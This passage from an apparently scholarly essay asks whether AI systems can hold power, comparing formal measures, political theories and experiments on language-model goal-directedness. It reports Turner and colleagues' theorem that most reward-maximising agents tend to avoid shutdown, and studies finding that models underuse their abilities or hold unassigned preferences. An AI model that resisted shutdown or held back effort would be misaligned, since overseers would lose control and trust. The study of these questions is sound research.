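It also wouldn't help if someone secretly swapped an interface's controls. Suppose an interface gives a person whichever of two things she chooses 90% of the time. If the controls are swapped and she keeps using it as before, she will never get what she wants, but her actions will carry just as much information about the result. She is in the same position as the master in the Plautus example before he understood what was happening.

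### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham put goals back at the centre. Their 2025 measure of an individual's power is:

*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ

The sum runs over the goals *g* that the person might have, and *V*(*g*) is the probability that she would attain *g* if she pursued it. If she can choose any of *k* goals and be sure to attain it, *W* is log₂ *k*, so a free choice among three valleys again gives 1.58 bits.

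The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable results over uncertain ones. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, she has zero bits when ζ = 2.

The probabilities *V*(*g*) come from a model of how people really behave. With some probability, a person follows habits or social norms. Otherwise, she tends to pick actions that look better to her, but doesn't always pick the best one. Her beliefs about what other people will do may also be wrong. Heitzig and Potham distinguish what she expects to happen from the AI system's best estimate of what would happen, and only the estimate counts towards her power. The steering definition also takes account of what an actor knows and how well it can plan.

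*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the formula from explicit requirements. For example, relabelling the goals or adding an unattainable one should not change a person's measured power, and their total power in two unrelated situations should be the sum of their power in each. This last requirement makes the logarithm necessary, whereas in 2025 Heitzig and Potham had called their choice of it somewhat arbitrary. They also discount goals that take longer to attain.

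When a measure of power allows for human error, adding options can reduce a person's power. In one case, an AI system decides how many options to offer someone who makes more mistakes as the number of options grows. If her rationality parameter is 3 and ζ is 2, she has the most power with about 19 options, roughly 2.4 bits, though she would pick the one she wanted only about half the time. With 100 options she would have 1.5 bits, compared with 6.6 for someone who never made mistakes.

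The formula counts some luck as power. A resident with no influence has a power of 0 bits if the clinic is certain to go to the eastern valley, but −1.58 bits if the three valleys have equal chances. The first value is higher because a certain outcome reliably satisfies one of her possible goals, even though her steering margins are zero in both cases.

The following table shows all the measures applied to the clinic at a 10% and a 30% chance of opposition, with ζ = 2 and no discounting.

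| | Committee, 10% | Assistant, 10% | Committee, 30% | Assistant, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Reachable lotteries | smaller set | larger set | larger set | smaller set |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Goal attainment (bits) | 1.18 | 1.24 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

In this simple example, the measures agree because each actor succeeds equally often whichever valley it wants, and every measure rises with that success rate. The measures don't always agree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each and ranked the states in several ways. Every outcome was a possible goal and no controls were swapped, so neither of the problems with empowerment could arise. Even so, the ranking by empowerment had an average correlation of only 0.58 with the ranking by a quantity that rises with goal attainment, where 1 means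 the same order.

### Time and skill

An agent's measured power can also depend on how far ahead we look. Turner and colleagues compare two positions. In the first, the agent can stay in either of two states indefinitely. In the second, it can stay in one state but must leave the other after one step. If only the next step matters, both positions have a POWER of 2/3. As γ approaches 1, so that the distant future matters almost as much as the present, the second position's POWER falls to about 0.58, while the first's stays at 2/3.

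Empowerment requires a choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, its value depends on whether that number is odd or even, so it does not converge as the number grows. They accept that counting whole sequences of states instead of only the last state might fix such cases, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do count whole sequences. Tarsney's relations have no discount rate, but they compare only final outcomes, so the description of an outcome has to include anything that matters about timing.

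For the clinic, the ranking could depend on the time horizon. If opponents need a year to organise, the chance of opposition over the next month is close to zero, and the assistant ranks higher. Over several years, the committee probably ranks higher.

The assumption of perfect play causes a different kind of error. Almost anyone could buy a winning lottery ticket through some sequence of actions, and POWER counts that sequence, although Turner and colleagues agree that it seems wrong to say that people therefore have the power to win the lottery. If some message would persuade every opponent to leave the assistant switched on, POWER is calculated as if the assistant would send it, even if nothing in its training would help it find the right words. Tarsney's relations also include every strategy, even those the agent could not work out.

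Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows. In their example, an agent could end up in any of five states, but two of them can each be reached only by a single action among an astronomical number of others. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the agent has a POWER of 0.50 when it knows nothing and acts at random, 0.75 when it can find three of the states, and 0.83 when it can find all five. The environment is the same in all three cases, so the agent gains power only by learning.

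This version fits the steering definition better, as does Heitzig and Potham's measure, but both require an accurate model of how the agent would behave if it had different goals. Researchers could partly test such a model for an AI system by giving the system different goals and observing what it does, which is harder to do with a government.

### Several agents

These formulas mostly treat everyone else as part of the environment. Tarsney illustrates the difficulty this creates with friends ordering a pizza together, each of whom would go along with any topping another suggested. On his definition, each friend has absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty.

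*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* defines a player's POWER as the payoff she could get, averaged over possible goals, by responding as well as possible to the other players' strategies. Suppose three friends want different toppings on a shared pizza, and each gets a payoff of 1 if hers is chosen. If everyone defers, any of them could get her topping by speaking up, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 3. If they all insist and draw lots, each has at best a one in three chance, so the total is 1.

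In constant-sum games generally, where one player's gain is always another's loss, the players' POWER adds up to at least the total payoff available. The sum equals that total, and power is scarce in this sense, exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them could gain by changing strategy alone. This is because a player's best response to the others never gives her less than she is already getting.

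This version shows the assistant's permitted power. Its POWER is 0.95 relative to opponents who leave it alone and 1/3 relative to opponents who switch it off, and the difference comes entirely from what the opponents do. Anyone giving a single figure for its power would have to specify or predict their strategies.

Adding agents causes problems for the other measures too. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* notes that the standard formula for empowerment doesn't extend directly to agents that interact. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of the environments tested. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER tends to disempower other agents.

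Measuring power also requires deciding which agents to count. The clinic example treats the committee as a single agent, but its members may have little power individually. Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest measuring a group's collective power by how well its members could attain shared goals together. A company's power could be measured the same way.

### What the agent is made of

These formulas need a set of states or outcomes, a set of actions and the probabilities that connect them. POWER and the measure by Heitzig and Potham also need a list of possible goals, while empowerment and Tarsney's relations do not. None of the formulas refers to a body, a brain or consciousness. Turner and colleagues illustrate POWER with a physically restrained person, who has little of it, and then apply it to an agent playing Pac-Man. Tarsney writes about AI agents but uses friends ordering pizza as an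 example.

Heitzig and Potham's formula for an individual's power would work equally well for an AI system, but they add up only humans' power because they want AI systems to protect it. They note that their robot might inadvertently gain more power for itself than for the people it helps, for example by making scientific discoveries that only it can understand.

A modeller still has to decide that something is an agent before applying a formula to it. If someone listed "flood the east" and "flood the west" as the river's actions, the river would get a positive score on every measure, even though it has no way to choose between them. The formula would not reveal this mistake, so the modeller needs separate evidence about whether a system chooses actions in pursuit of goals.

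### Thorstad's criticism

Turner and colleagues introduced POWER to prove theorems about which actions are best for most goals. Suppose going right gives an agent equivalents of all the options it would have by going left, plus some extra ones. For every goal that favours going left, swapping the rewards of the equivalent options gives a goal that favours going right. So, under certain conditions, going right is optimal for at least half of the versions of any goal that can be made by rearranging its rewards. If being shut down leaves only one possible future, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will tend to avoid shutdown. For the same reason, most goals in Pac-Man favour not being eaten by ghosts straight away.

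According to Tarsney, the philosopher David Thorstad concluded that formal arguments of this kind don't establish their conclusions and, in particular, don't strongly support worries about catastrophic risk from AI. Tarsney also notes that such theorems make substantial assumptions about the agent's goals and the decisions it faces. Turner and colleagues caution that real tasks are often only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems would seek power.

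This debate is about whether agents would *seek* power. The theorems start from how much power each position gives and draw conclusions about which position an agent would choose. If Thorstad is right, we can't learn much about real AI systems from those conclusions, but that doesn't change how much power each position gives.

In an example from Turner and colleagues, the option with more POWER can be the worse choice, even for a perfect planner. An agent can go to a place from which it can reach three destinations, or take a quicker route that leads to only two of them. With random rewards and a very patient agent, the place with three destinations has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But going there is the better choice only when the best destination is the one the quicker route can't reach, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, the quicker route gets the agent to the best destination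 sooner.

Tarsney thinks the argument from power-seeking still has some force for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility. He thinks the argument may have little predictive value in a world with many competing actors, where pursuing power is risky and takes a lot of resources. Whether the clinic assistant would have sought its planning job doesn't affect its score. Its POWER is 0.95 when nobody objects because someone gave it that job.

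## Definitions of power that leave machines out

The formal measures apply to anything modelled as an agent, because they depend only on what the agent could bring about. Many political theorists think these measures leave out what is distinctive about power. In their accounts, power rests on consent, reasons or recognized rights, which exist only among members of a society. If they are right, the argument that AI systems can have power fails, because it starts by equating power with robust steering.

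Two invented systems make these accounts easier to compare. A political campaign runs a canvassing system that chats with voters to win their support for a candidate. A bank runs a lending system that approves or refuses loan applications without a person checking them. Both systems steer, at least while nobody interferes. The canvassing system would make different arguments if it worked for the other candidate. The lending system would approve different people if the bank told it to favour first-time buyers rather than keep losses low.

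The canvassing system's steering is easy to overlook because its effect on each voter may be tiny. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) points out that shifting each person in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent could have a very significant effect overall. Suppose a million people vote independently, each equally likely to choose either of two candidates, and the system raises its candidate's chance with each voter from 50% to 50.1%. Its steering margin is 0.001 for any one vote but about 0.48 for the election, because the candidate's chance of winning rises to about 98%. Real votes are not independent, and if the whole electorate typically swings by about two percentage points either way, the same increase gives the system a margin of only about 0.02 for the election.

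### Lukes on wants and agendas

*The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) retells the debate about where to look for power that led to Steven Lukes's account. Robert Dahl looked at open decisions and asked who prevailed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that some actors can keep an issue from ever coming up for decision. Lukes went further and argued that the deepest form of power shapes what people want and what they can imagine. His best argument is that an observer who looks only for conflict will miss the most complete domination, since the people under it don't complain.

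The steering definition covers Lukes's deepest form of power as a case of steering in which the outcome is another person's aim. Suppose years of propaganda have taught a voter to want exactly what the ruling party offers. Although she always gets what she wants, her steering margin is zero if the party would have done the same whatever she wanted. The party, however, has steered her wants.

Measuring the power to set an agenda takes more care. A steering margin is relative to a list of outcomes, and whoever draws up the list may have power that no margin based on it captures. In the clinic example, the committee chooses among three valleys, but somebody had already decided that the region would get a clinic rather than a bus service to the nearest hospital. To measure that person's power, an observer has to add the bus service to the list.

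Nothing in Lukes's account excludes AI systems, including current ones. His 1974 definition requires that power go against the interests of the person subject to it, which gives odd results for the two systems. The lending system would exercise power over a creditworthy applicant when it refused her a loan, but not over an applicant whom the refusal saved from ruinous debt. The canvassing system would exercise power only over voters for whom its candidate was a bad choice. Lukes later accepted that he had defined domination, which is only one kind of power. Without the condition about interests, both systems count as exercising power in more cases.

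Tumin and Edelmann think AI adds another form, "pre-emptive power", which works by forecasting what is likely to happen and acting before anyone faces a visible decision. Their examples include software that determines which patients look high-risk on a clinician's screen and which cases reach the top of an investigator's queue. A lending system could work this way by choosing who sees a mortgage advertisement, so that the people it passes over have no refusal to contest. This looks like Bachrach and Baratz's control of agendas, carried out faster and for far more people, and it may not need its own category. Tumin and Edelmann also locate this power in whole arrangements of data, models, staff and rules, not in the technology alone. On that view, it is harder to say where the powerful thing begins and ends than whether a machine can have power.

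### Arendt on acting together

In *On Violence* (1969), Hannah Arendt rejected the tradition that treats power as effective command. If power were effective command, she argued, nothing would be more powerful than a gun, and it would be hard to say how a policeman's order differs from a gunman's. She defined power as the human ability to act in concert. It belongs to a group and lasts only while the group stays together. Someone who is "in power" has been empowered by a number of people to act in their name. A single person has only strength, and a gunman uses violence, which relies on implements.

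Revolutions are Arendt's best evidence. Governments have always had far better weapons than their citizens, yet there were many revolutions in the seventy years before she wrote, and some succeeded. Weapons are of little use to a government once the people who carry them stop obeying. Even a tyrant needs helpers, and Arendt agreed with Montesquieu that tyranny is the most violent form of government and the least powerful.

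Arendt's definition excludes the canvassing system and the lending system, but it also excludes any single human being. The canvassing system might help a movement to form, and the power would then belong to the movement. The lending system would be one of the bank's implements. She wrote that implements multiply natural strength until, in the last stage of their development, they "can substitute for it", so on her account machines can do a great deal without having power.

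Hannah Arendt described power as a human ability to act in concert, which rules out AI systems, but her reasons are less restrictive than her wording. She argued that a government's power comes from support that people could withdraw, and she insisted that such support is never unquestioning. A system that carries out every order gives no support in this sense, because it could not have refused. A system that could refuse but stayed with a project anyway would be harder to exclude on her reasons, though someone would have to show that any refusal would be more than obedience to another instruction from its developer.

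The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence* describes Arendt's example of perfectly obedient "robot soldiers", the only thing that could free rulers from depending on their citizens' support. A ruler with such an army would have vast means of violence but, in Arendt's sense, hardly any power. On the steering definition, he might have more power than any ruler before him. Her vocabulary is useful for explaining that his regime would be wrong because nobody had consented to it. But it would be a poor guide for monitoring concentration of power, because an observer would have to report that power was vanishing just as one man became able to decide everything.

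### Forst on giving reasons

The critical theorist Rainer Forst (2015), in *Noumenal Power*, defines power as an actor's ability to motivate other people to think or do something they would not otherwise have thought or done. He calls power "noumenal", from the Greek word for thought, because it works through reasons that the other person accepts. These reasons need not be good ones, and can come from a threat, a seduction or a false ideology as well as from a sound recommendation. Under this definition, physically carrying a handcuffed person away is not an exercise of power, because that person doesn't do anything.

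On Forst's account, an actor can lose power without losing any resources. A kidnapper has power while the family believes his threats. If they stop taking him seriously, he can still kill the hostage, but for Forst that would be a sign that he had lost his power. Likewise, people may welcome a tank as a liberator, fear it as an enemy, or see it as an enemy but no longer fear it, and counting tanks does not distinguish these cases.

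Forst requires the person subject to power to be capable of acting for reasons, but he requires less of the actor who has power. Besch (2021), in *Is Power Noumenal in Nature?*, quotes passages in which Forst requires the influence to be intentional, since otherwise it would be a mere effect. An AI system is therefore excluded only if it has no intentions, and that depends on the system. The steering definition similarly requires an actor to have aims that outcomes can follow.

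The canvassing system fits Forst's account very well, provided it has something like intentions, because all it does is give people reasons. The lending system fits poorly. An applicant it refuses may rent a flat instead of buying one. The system created her reason for renting, but it did not aim to make her rent. It does have power in Forst's sense over applicants it induces to pay off their debts first, and over bank clerks who accept its verdict as a reason to withhold the money. If another program withholds the money, Forst's definition leaves out most of what happened to the applicant.

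Besch thinks the trouble lies in the claim that all power is noumenal, which he reads in three ways. If it means that power affects people's reasons, the claim is trivial, since tasty strawberries also give people a reason to eat them. If it means that power must work through argument and discussion, the claim is false, because actors often use other means. The third reading counts anything that gets people to act intentionally as the actor wishes, including bribes and spiked drinks. Besch objects with the example of someone who wants to keep villagers off the streets after midnight without revealing this aim, and so drugs the water supply. The villagers are asleep at midnight, so they comply with this secret curfew without doing anything intentionally, yet it seems natural to say that this person has exercised power over them.

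Forst could reply that drugging people is force and not power. Besch finds this implausible, and adds that someone who had to persuade the villagers would have had *less* power than someone who could drug them. The curfew is a straightforward case of power on the steering definition, since the streets are empty because somebody wanted them empty. In *Noumenal power revisited* (2018), Forst replied to other critics by extending his account to ways of producing reasons that people don't reflect on or see through. This extension covers hidden persuasion but not drugging villagers to sleep. *Power and normativity* (2024), a discussion note, uses the theory of action to examine Forst's treatment of force and violence, and also gives reasons for a definition that does not build in norms.

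Cases like the curfew are common where software enforces rules. Lazar discusses "technological management", which shapes behaviour by making some actions impossible instead of penalizing them. In one of his examples, a car stops working when its driver misses a lease payment. Knowing this could happen gives the driver a reason to pay, as Forst would expect. But once the car has stopped, she stays at home whether or not she accepts any justification for it.

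### Authority and office

On authority-based views, having power means having a recognized right to decide, usually because of an office. The model is a judge, who can send someone to prison with words that would do nothing if a passer-by said them. Such views can explain why power survives when officeholders change and why a policeman's order differs from a gunman's. Arendt distinguished authority from power, but her description of authority is useful here. She said its hallmark is that people obey without question, so neither force nor persuasion is needed. A father can therefore lose his authority by beating his child or by starting to argue with him.

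These views reverse how the two systems compare. The canvassing system has to argue with voters, which shows that it has no authority over them. The lending system may have a lot of authority if the bank's staff and customers treat its decisions as final. But it holds no office in its own name, because the bank is the lender and the system decides on the bank's behalf, as Luna does for Andon Labs.

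Definitions that tie power to an office or legal status exclude machines only for now, because people create these positions and decide who may fill them. The holder's personal qualities can matter little. Arendt notes that even a drunk priest can grant valid absolution. Companies gained the legal right to own property, make contracts and sue without anyone having to show that they had minds. A legislature could give an AI system a comparable position, whether or not it should.

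Recognized authority is also neither necessary nor sufficient for getting one's way. In a New York subway incident that Arendt describes, a train's doors failed and the transit authorities asked the passengers to leave. The passengers refused, and the line stopped for four hours, affecting more than 50,000 people. The officials still had their offices and the formal right to give the instruction, but for those hours they could not steer the passengers off the train. A burglar who empties a safe, by contrast, steers an outcome with no right to do so. Authority is better understood as one cause of steering, often a very effective one.

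### The people behind the system

Even if no definition rules AI systems out, there may be a political reason not to call them powerful. Talking about the power of AI may distract people from the fact that somebody owns it. For example, a bank that tells an applicant "the system declined your loan" draws attention away from the managers who bought the system, set its target and profit from the results.

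Lazar supplies much of the evidence for this worry. His "Automatic Authorities" are automated systems that actors use to exercise power by determining what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. He calls them force multipliers, which let fewer people have larger effects on more lives. One example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Previously, an individual could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislation or the courts, but the chief executive of the company behind COMPAS could do so by choosing one understanding of fairness over another.

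Google and Apple had similar influence during the COVID-19 pandemic. Contact-tracing apps could not work well on phones without the companies' Bluetooth protocol. The companies chose a decentralized design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. In doing so, they settled a public question that Lazar thinks health authorities should have decided. Saying that "the app" had this power would obscure the fact that the two companies made the choice.

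Lazar still thinks AI systems can have power. In his view, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. If an AI system's designers or deployers effectively control it, the power is theirs. He adds that meeting these conditions requires much less than moral agency or consciousness, and that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude seem "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users.

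Lazar's conditions overlap with the steering definition but treat control differently. Suppose the people who deployed the clinic assistant can switch it off at any time. By Lazar's test, they have the power, but on the steering definition the assistant still has permitted power. If control is described as a matter of degree, the definition alone does not determine how much of the power belongs to the assistant and how much to the people who deployed it.

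Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further than Lazar and propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They stress that this claim is about how the systems function and does not make them persons or conscious beings. In their view, something functions as an actor when others must organize their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. A market does not qualify because it has no clear boundaries and produces no decisions of its own. A lending system could qualify, especially once the bank has redesigned its procedures around it and would struggle to lend without it.

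This criterion avoids difficult questions about minds, but it counts too many things as actors. A traffic light meets it, because drivers must organize their behaviour around the light, respond to its signals and put up with its timing. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list further qualities that would exclude a simple traffic light, such as opacity and drawing on information from many sources, but these are not part of the criterion, which measures whether people treat something as an actor. An owner can encourage that. A bank could make its lending system more of an actor simply by forbidding staff to overrule it. The ban would also make the system's steering more robust against the staff. But the managers could lift the ban, so applying the steering definition to them as well would show how much of that robustness depended on their choice.

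The objection is therefore strongest against descriptions that mention the system and leave out its owner. It doesn't show that the system has no power, since the bank's statement to the applicant can be both true and evasive. Tumin and Edelmann suggest questions whose answers would make the statement less evasive, including who set the system's objectives, who chose its data, who designed how it can be overridden and who is accountable when it goes wrong.

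Calling AI a tool can be misleading too. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that because the law classifies AI as a product or a platform, it often notices concentrated algorithmic power only after design choices have changed institutions. How much harm each description does depends on how much control the owner has over the system. Calling the bank's lending system a tool leaves out very little if the bank can adjust it at will. But Lazar thinks some systems may work at a speed and scale that their owners cannot effectively control, and naming the owner of such a system gives the false impression that somebody is in charge.

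### One concept or several

The steering definition can cover much of what rival definitions describe, since actors can steer by shaping wants, giving reasons or holding office. Arendt's account is the exception. A ruler with robot soldiers could steer almost everything, but she would still deny that he had power. No fact about the ruler would settle this disagreement, because Arendt wants a concept that separates politics based on consent from rule by violence, and the steering definition was not designed to do this.

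Lazar focuses on power-over rather than power-to because he thinks questions about power-to mostly concern how a society should share out abilities and resources, which theories of distributive justice already cover. Power-over raises further moral questions because it places some people above others, even when those with power treat the others well. This is a good reason to use the narrower concept of power-over when judging relations between people. The concept works less well for tracking who can determine what happens, since an actor with enough automated labour could reshape a country while giving orders to hardly anyone.

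It seems best, then, to accept several concepts of power and say which one is in use. A modest version of the argument's first step still holds. Robust steering is a suitable concept for finding out which actors can determine outcomes, and it does not exclude AI systems in advance. Someone who prefers Arendt's definition can accept all the argument's claims about steering and refuse to call it power, but would still need another word for what the ruler with robot soldiers has.

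The steering definition also has a drawback, since a steering margin doesn't measure legitimacy. Lazar argues that good results aren't enough, and that the right actors must also hold power and exercise it in the right way. Two banks could use lending systems that make identical decisions, but one explains its refusals and treats similar applicants alike because the law requires it, while the other does so only because its current managers like the policy. An appeal that could reverse a decision would lower a system's margin when an applicant objects, so the steering definition would capture that safeguard, but not whether the bank owed the applicant an explanation or had any right to make the rules.

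Forst's concern with recognition is also missing. He holds that people subject to a social order have a right to justification, which includes standing to question the reasons others give them and to demand better ones. A system could serve an applicant's interests perfectly without treating her as entitled to question its reasons.

Finally, the steering definition does not establish who is responsible. Arendt described bureaucracy, an intricate system of offices, as "rule by Nobody", and she thought it the most tyrannical form of rule because no person can be held to account for what it does. A lending system that no manager fully understands could put loan applicants in the same position. The steering definition might correctly identify the system as having power over their loans, but applicants would still need a person or an institution that had to answer their complaints.

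## Which systems pursue goals: AI models, companies, markets

The bank's lending system can have power only if it has an aim that could have been different. According to the second step of the argument, any goal-directed system can steer, so we need a way to tell which systems are goal-directed. Everyday language is a poor guide. People say that a company wants a bigger market share, that the market wants lower interest rates and that evolution wanted giraffes to have long necks, but some of these statements describe a goal and others only a result.

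### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An engineer could trace the current through its circuits. Someone who knew the program could work out what its designers built it to do. Most opponents instead assume that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, so they expect a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that a system has goals if it is predictable in this way, and that nothing else inside it is needed to make those goals real.

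The stance seems to work for too many things. Someone could claim that a lectern wants to stay where it is, and the lectern's behavior would never contradict this. Dennett replied that the claim adds nothing, because we could already predict that the lectern would stay put, whereas few people could predict the chess computer's moves without the stance.

This reply seems to make whether a system has goals depend on how well the observer can predict it by other means. Dennett imagined Martians who could calculate every human movement from physics without mentioning what anybody wanted. He thought they would still miss a real pattern. An investor who orders shares could have done so by telephone, by letter or through a friend. These involve completely different movements but share the result she wanted. The steering definition relies on the same kind of pattern, since it depends on what an actor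 would have done in other circumstances.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on this pattern. Under this test, a system is an agent if it would behave differently when its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider. But a company that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

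In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so running right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time and running left 30%. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse slipped to the other side with probability 0.75, these success rates would be reversed. A mouse that wanted cheese and had learned about the ice would then start running left.

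The same kind of experiment can separate goals from means. The mouse cares about its position only because of the cheese. If the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, changes to the ice would not affect its choice. But the answer depends on what the observer includes in the model. Someone who left out the cheese would conclude that the mouse's goal was to stand on the right.

A thermostat fails the test because it doesn't adapt when its actions have a different effect. It normally switches on a heater when the room is cold. If someone connects an air conditioner to the same switch, the thermostat will make a cold room colder and leave the air conditioner running. But designers who knew about the air conditioner would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. The thermostat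 alone still steers a little, because turning its dial from 18 to 22 degrees changes the temperature the room reaches in both mild and cold weather. This gives it a small amount of power over one outcome, which it loses when the heater's effect changes.

Whether a chess program passes depends on how it works. A traditional program stores the rules in one place and searches through possible moves and replies. If someone edits those rules so that a player with no legal move wins instead of drawing, the program will start trying to get its own pieces stuck, without further instruction. A neural network that learned ordinary chess and chooses its moves without searching would keep playing for checkmate until somebody retrained it. Kenton and colleagues argue similarly that when a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the training process is an agent, because it would produce different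 behaviour in a different environment, but the finished system usually isn't.

Language models are harder to classify. Their training ends before anyone uses them, but a user can tell a model in one sentence that the rules of chess have changed. If the model adapts its moves to the new rules, it passes the test without retraining.

### Measuring goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer for each change an experimenter tries. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses Dennett's idea to define a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is higher the better a candidate goal predicts a system's behaviour.

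1. Choose the decisions to examine and a candidate goal. Here, a mouse can run left or right, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse can see where it is, and the candidate goal is to get it.
2. Predict what the mouse would do if it had this goal, at every level of competence. At each level, the prediction is the most random behaviour that would achieve that much success, so that it assumes nothing else about the mouse.
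3. Find the level that best predicts what the mouse really does, and compare that prediction with a random guess.

In symbols:

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(*D*) − log(1/*n*)]

*D* is the option the mouse takes, *n* is the number of options, and π_β(*D*) is the predicted probability of that option when the mouse's competence is β. E is the average over what the mouse does.

Suppose the mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also puts the probability at 80%, and the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigns is −0.50. A random guess averages −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always ran towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always ran left would score 0, although its behaviour is just as regular, because the cheese is on the left only half the time.

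MEG measures how hard it is to explain behaviour as an accident. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since never getting the cheese is as unlikely by chance as always getting it. Success at an easier task earns a lower score. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target in a small simulated world, scores fell for agents that played perfectly, because more ways of behaving would have reached the target.

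MEG's weak point is the choice of goal in the first step. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing that. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. Like the measures of power, MEG gives the river a positive score (0.69) if an observer lists "flood the west" as one of its options. The causal test corrects this mistake, because the river would not behave differently if its floods had different effects.

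Some critics doubt that behaviour alone can settle what a system's goals are. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural methods struggle with vague goals, uncertainty and multiple agents. A system may also have a goal but fail at the task because it lacks the ability.

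### Language models with a given goal

Arghal and colleagues tried to address the problem of ability by looking at a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, to cross a grid of walls and open squares one step at a time. Rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect its performance. The model therefore changed where it went when the goal moved, as steering requires.

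The researchers also ran something close to the causal test. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. Its behaviour depended mostly, but not entirely, on whether the key was useful. When two routes were equally short, the model took the one with a useless key about two thirds of the time. The researchers suspect that it associates keys with making progress in games.

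When the model took a wrong turn, it might have been pursuing the goal with a mistaken idea of the grid. To check, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to use the model's internal activity to reconstruct a map of where the model seemed to place the walls, the goal and itself. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. But the map was rough, with about 70% of squares correct, and simple changes to the internal activity did not reliably change the model's moves. So it is unclear how much the model relied on anything like the map.

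Effort matters as well as ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use what it can do in pursuit of a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Researchers tested eight models on tasks with virtual blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, but each measurement of a block's height had a typical error of 10%. A careful model would measure every block several times. To estimate what full effort would achieve, the researchers recorded how accurately each model measured a block when measuring was its only task, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. If random pairs of blocks gave towers of 15 cm and full effort would give 17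 cm, a model whose real towers were 16 cm would have a goal-directedness of 0.5.

Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. They all took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. Prompting a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to the maximum.

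The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model. But all eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Everitt and colleagues also note that training may have taught models to give short answers and finish quickly. A model that skips measurements could be pursuing those goals effectively.

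Written plans are weaker evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk against the clock. Gemini mentioned the final goal in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Models gained an average of about 5.2 territories on turns when the plan mentioned the goal and about 4.1 on other turns. But Gemini mentioned the goal more often when it already held many territories, so being ahead may explain part of the difference in gains. A player can also pursue victory without writing it down.

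### Preferences nobody assigned

In the grid and block experiments, the researchers gave the model its goal. A model might also have preferences of its own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property.

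Preferences are circular if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random would make a quarter of all such triples circular, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. Larger models also tended to value an outcome according to what it was likely to lead to, as an agent would if it saw some things as means to others. In free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models more than 60% of the time named the option they had ranked highest.

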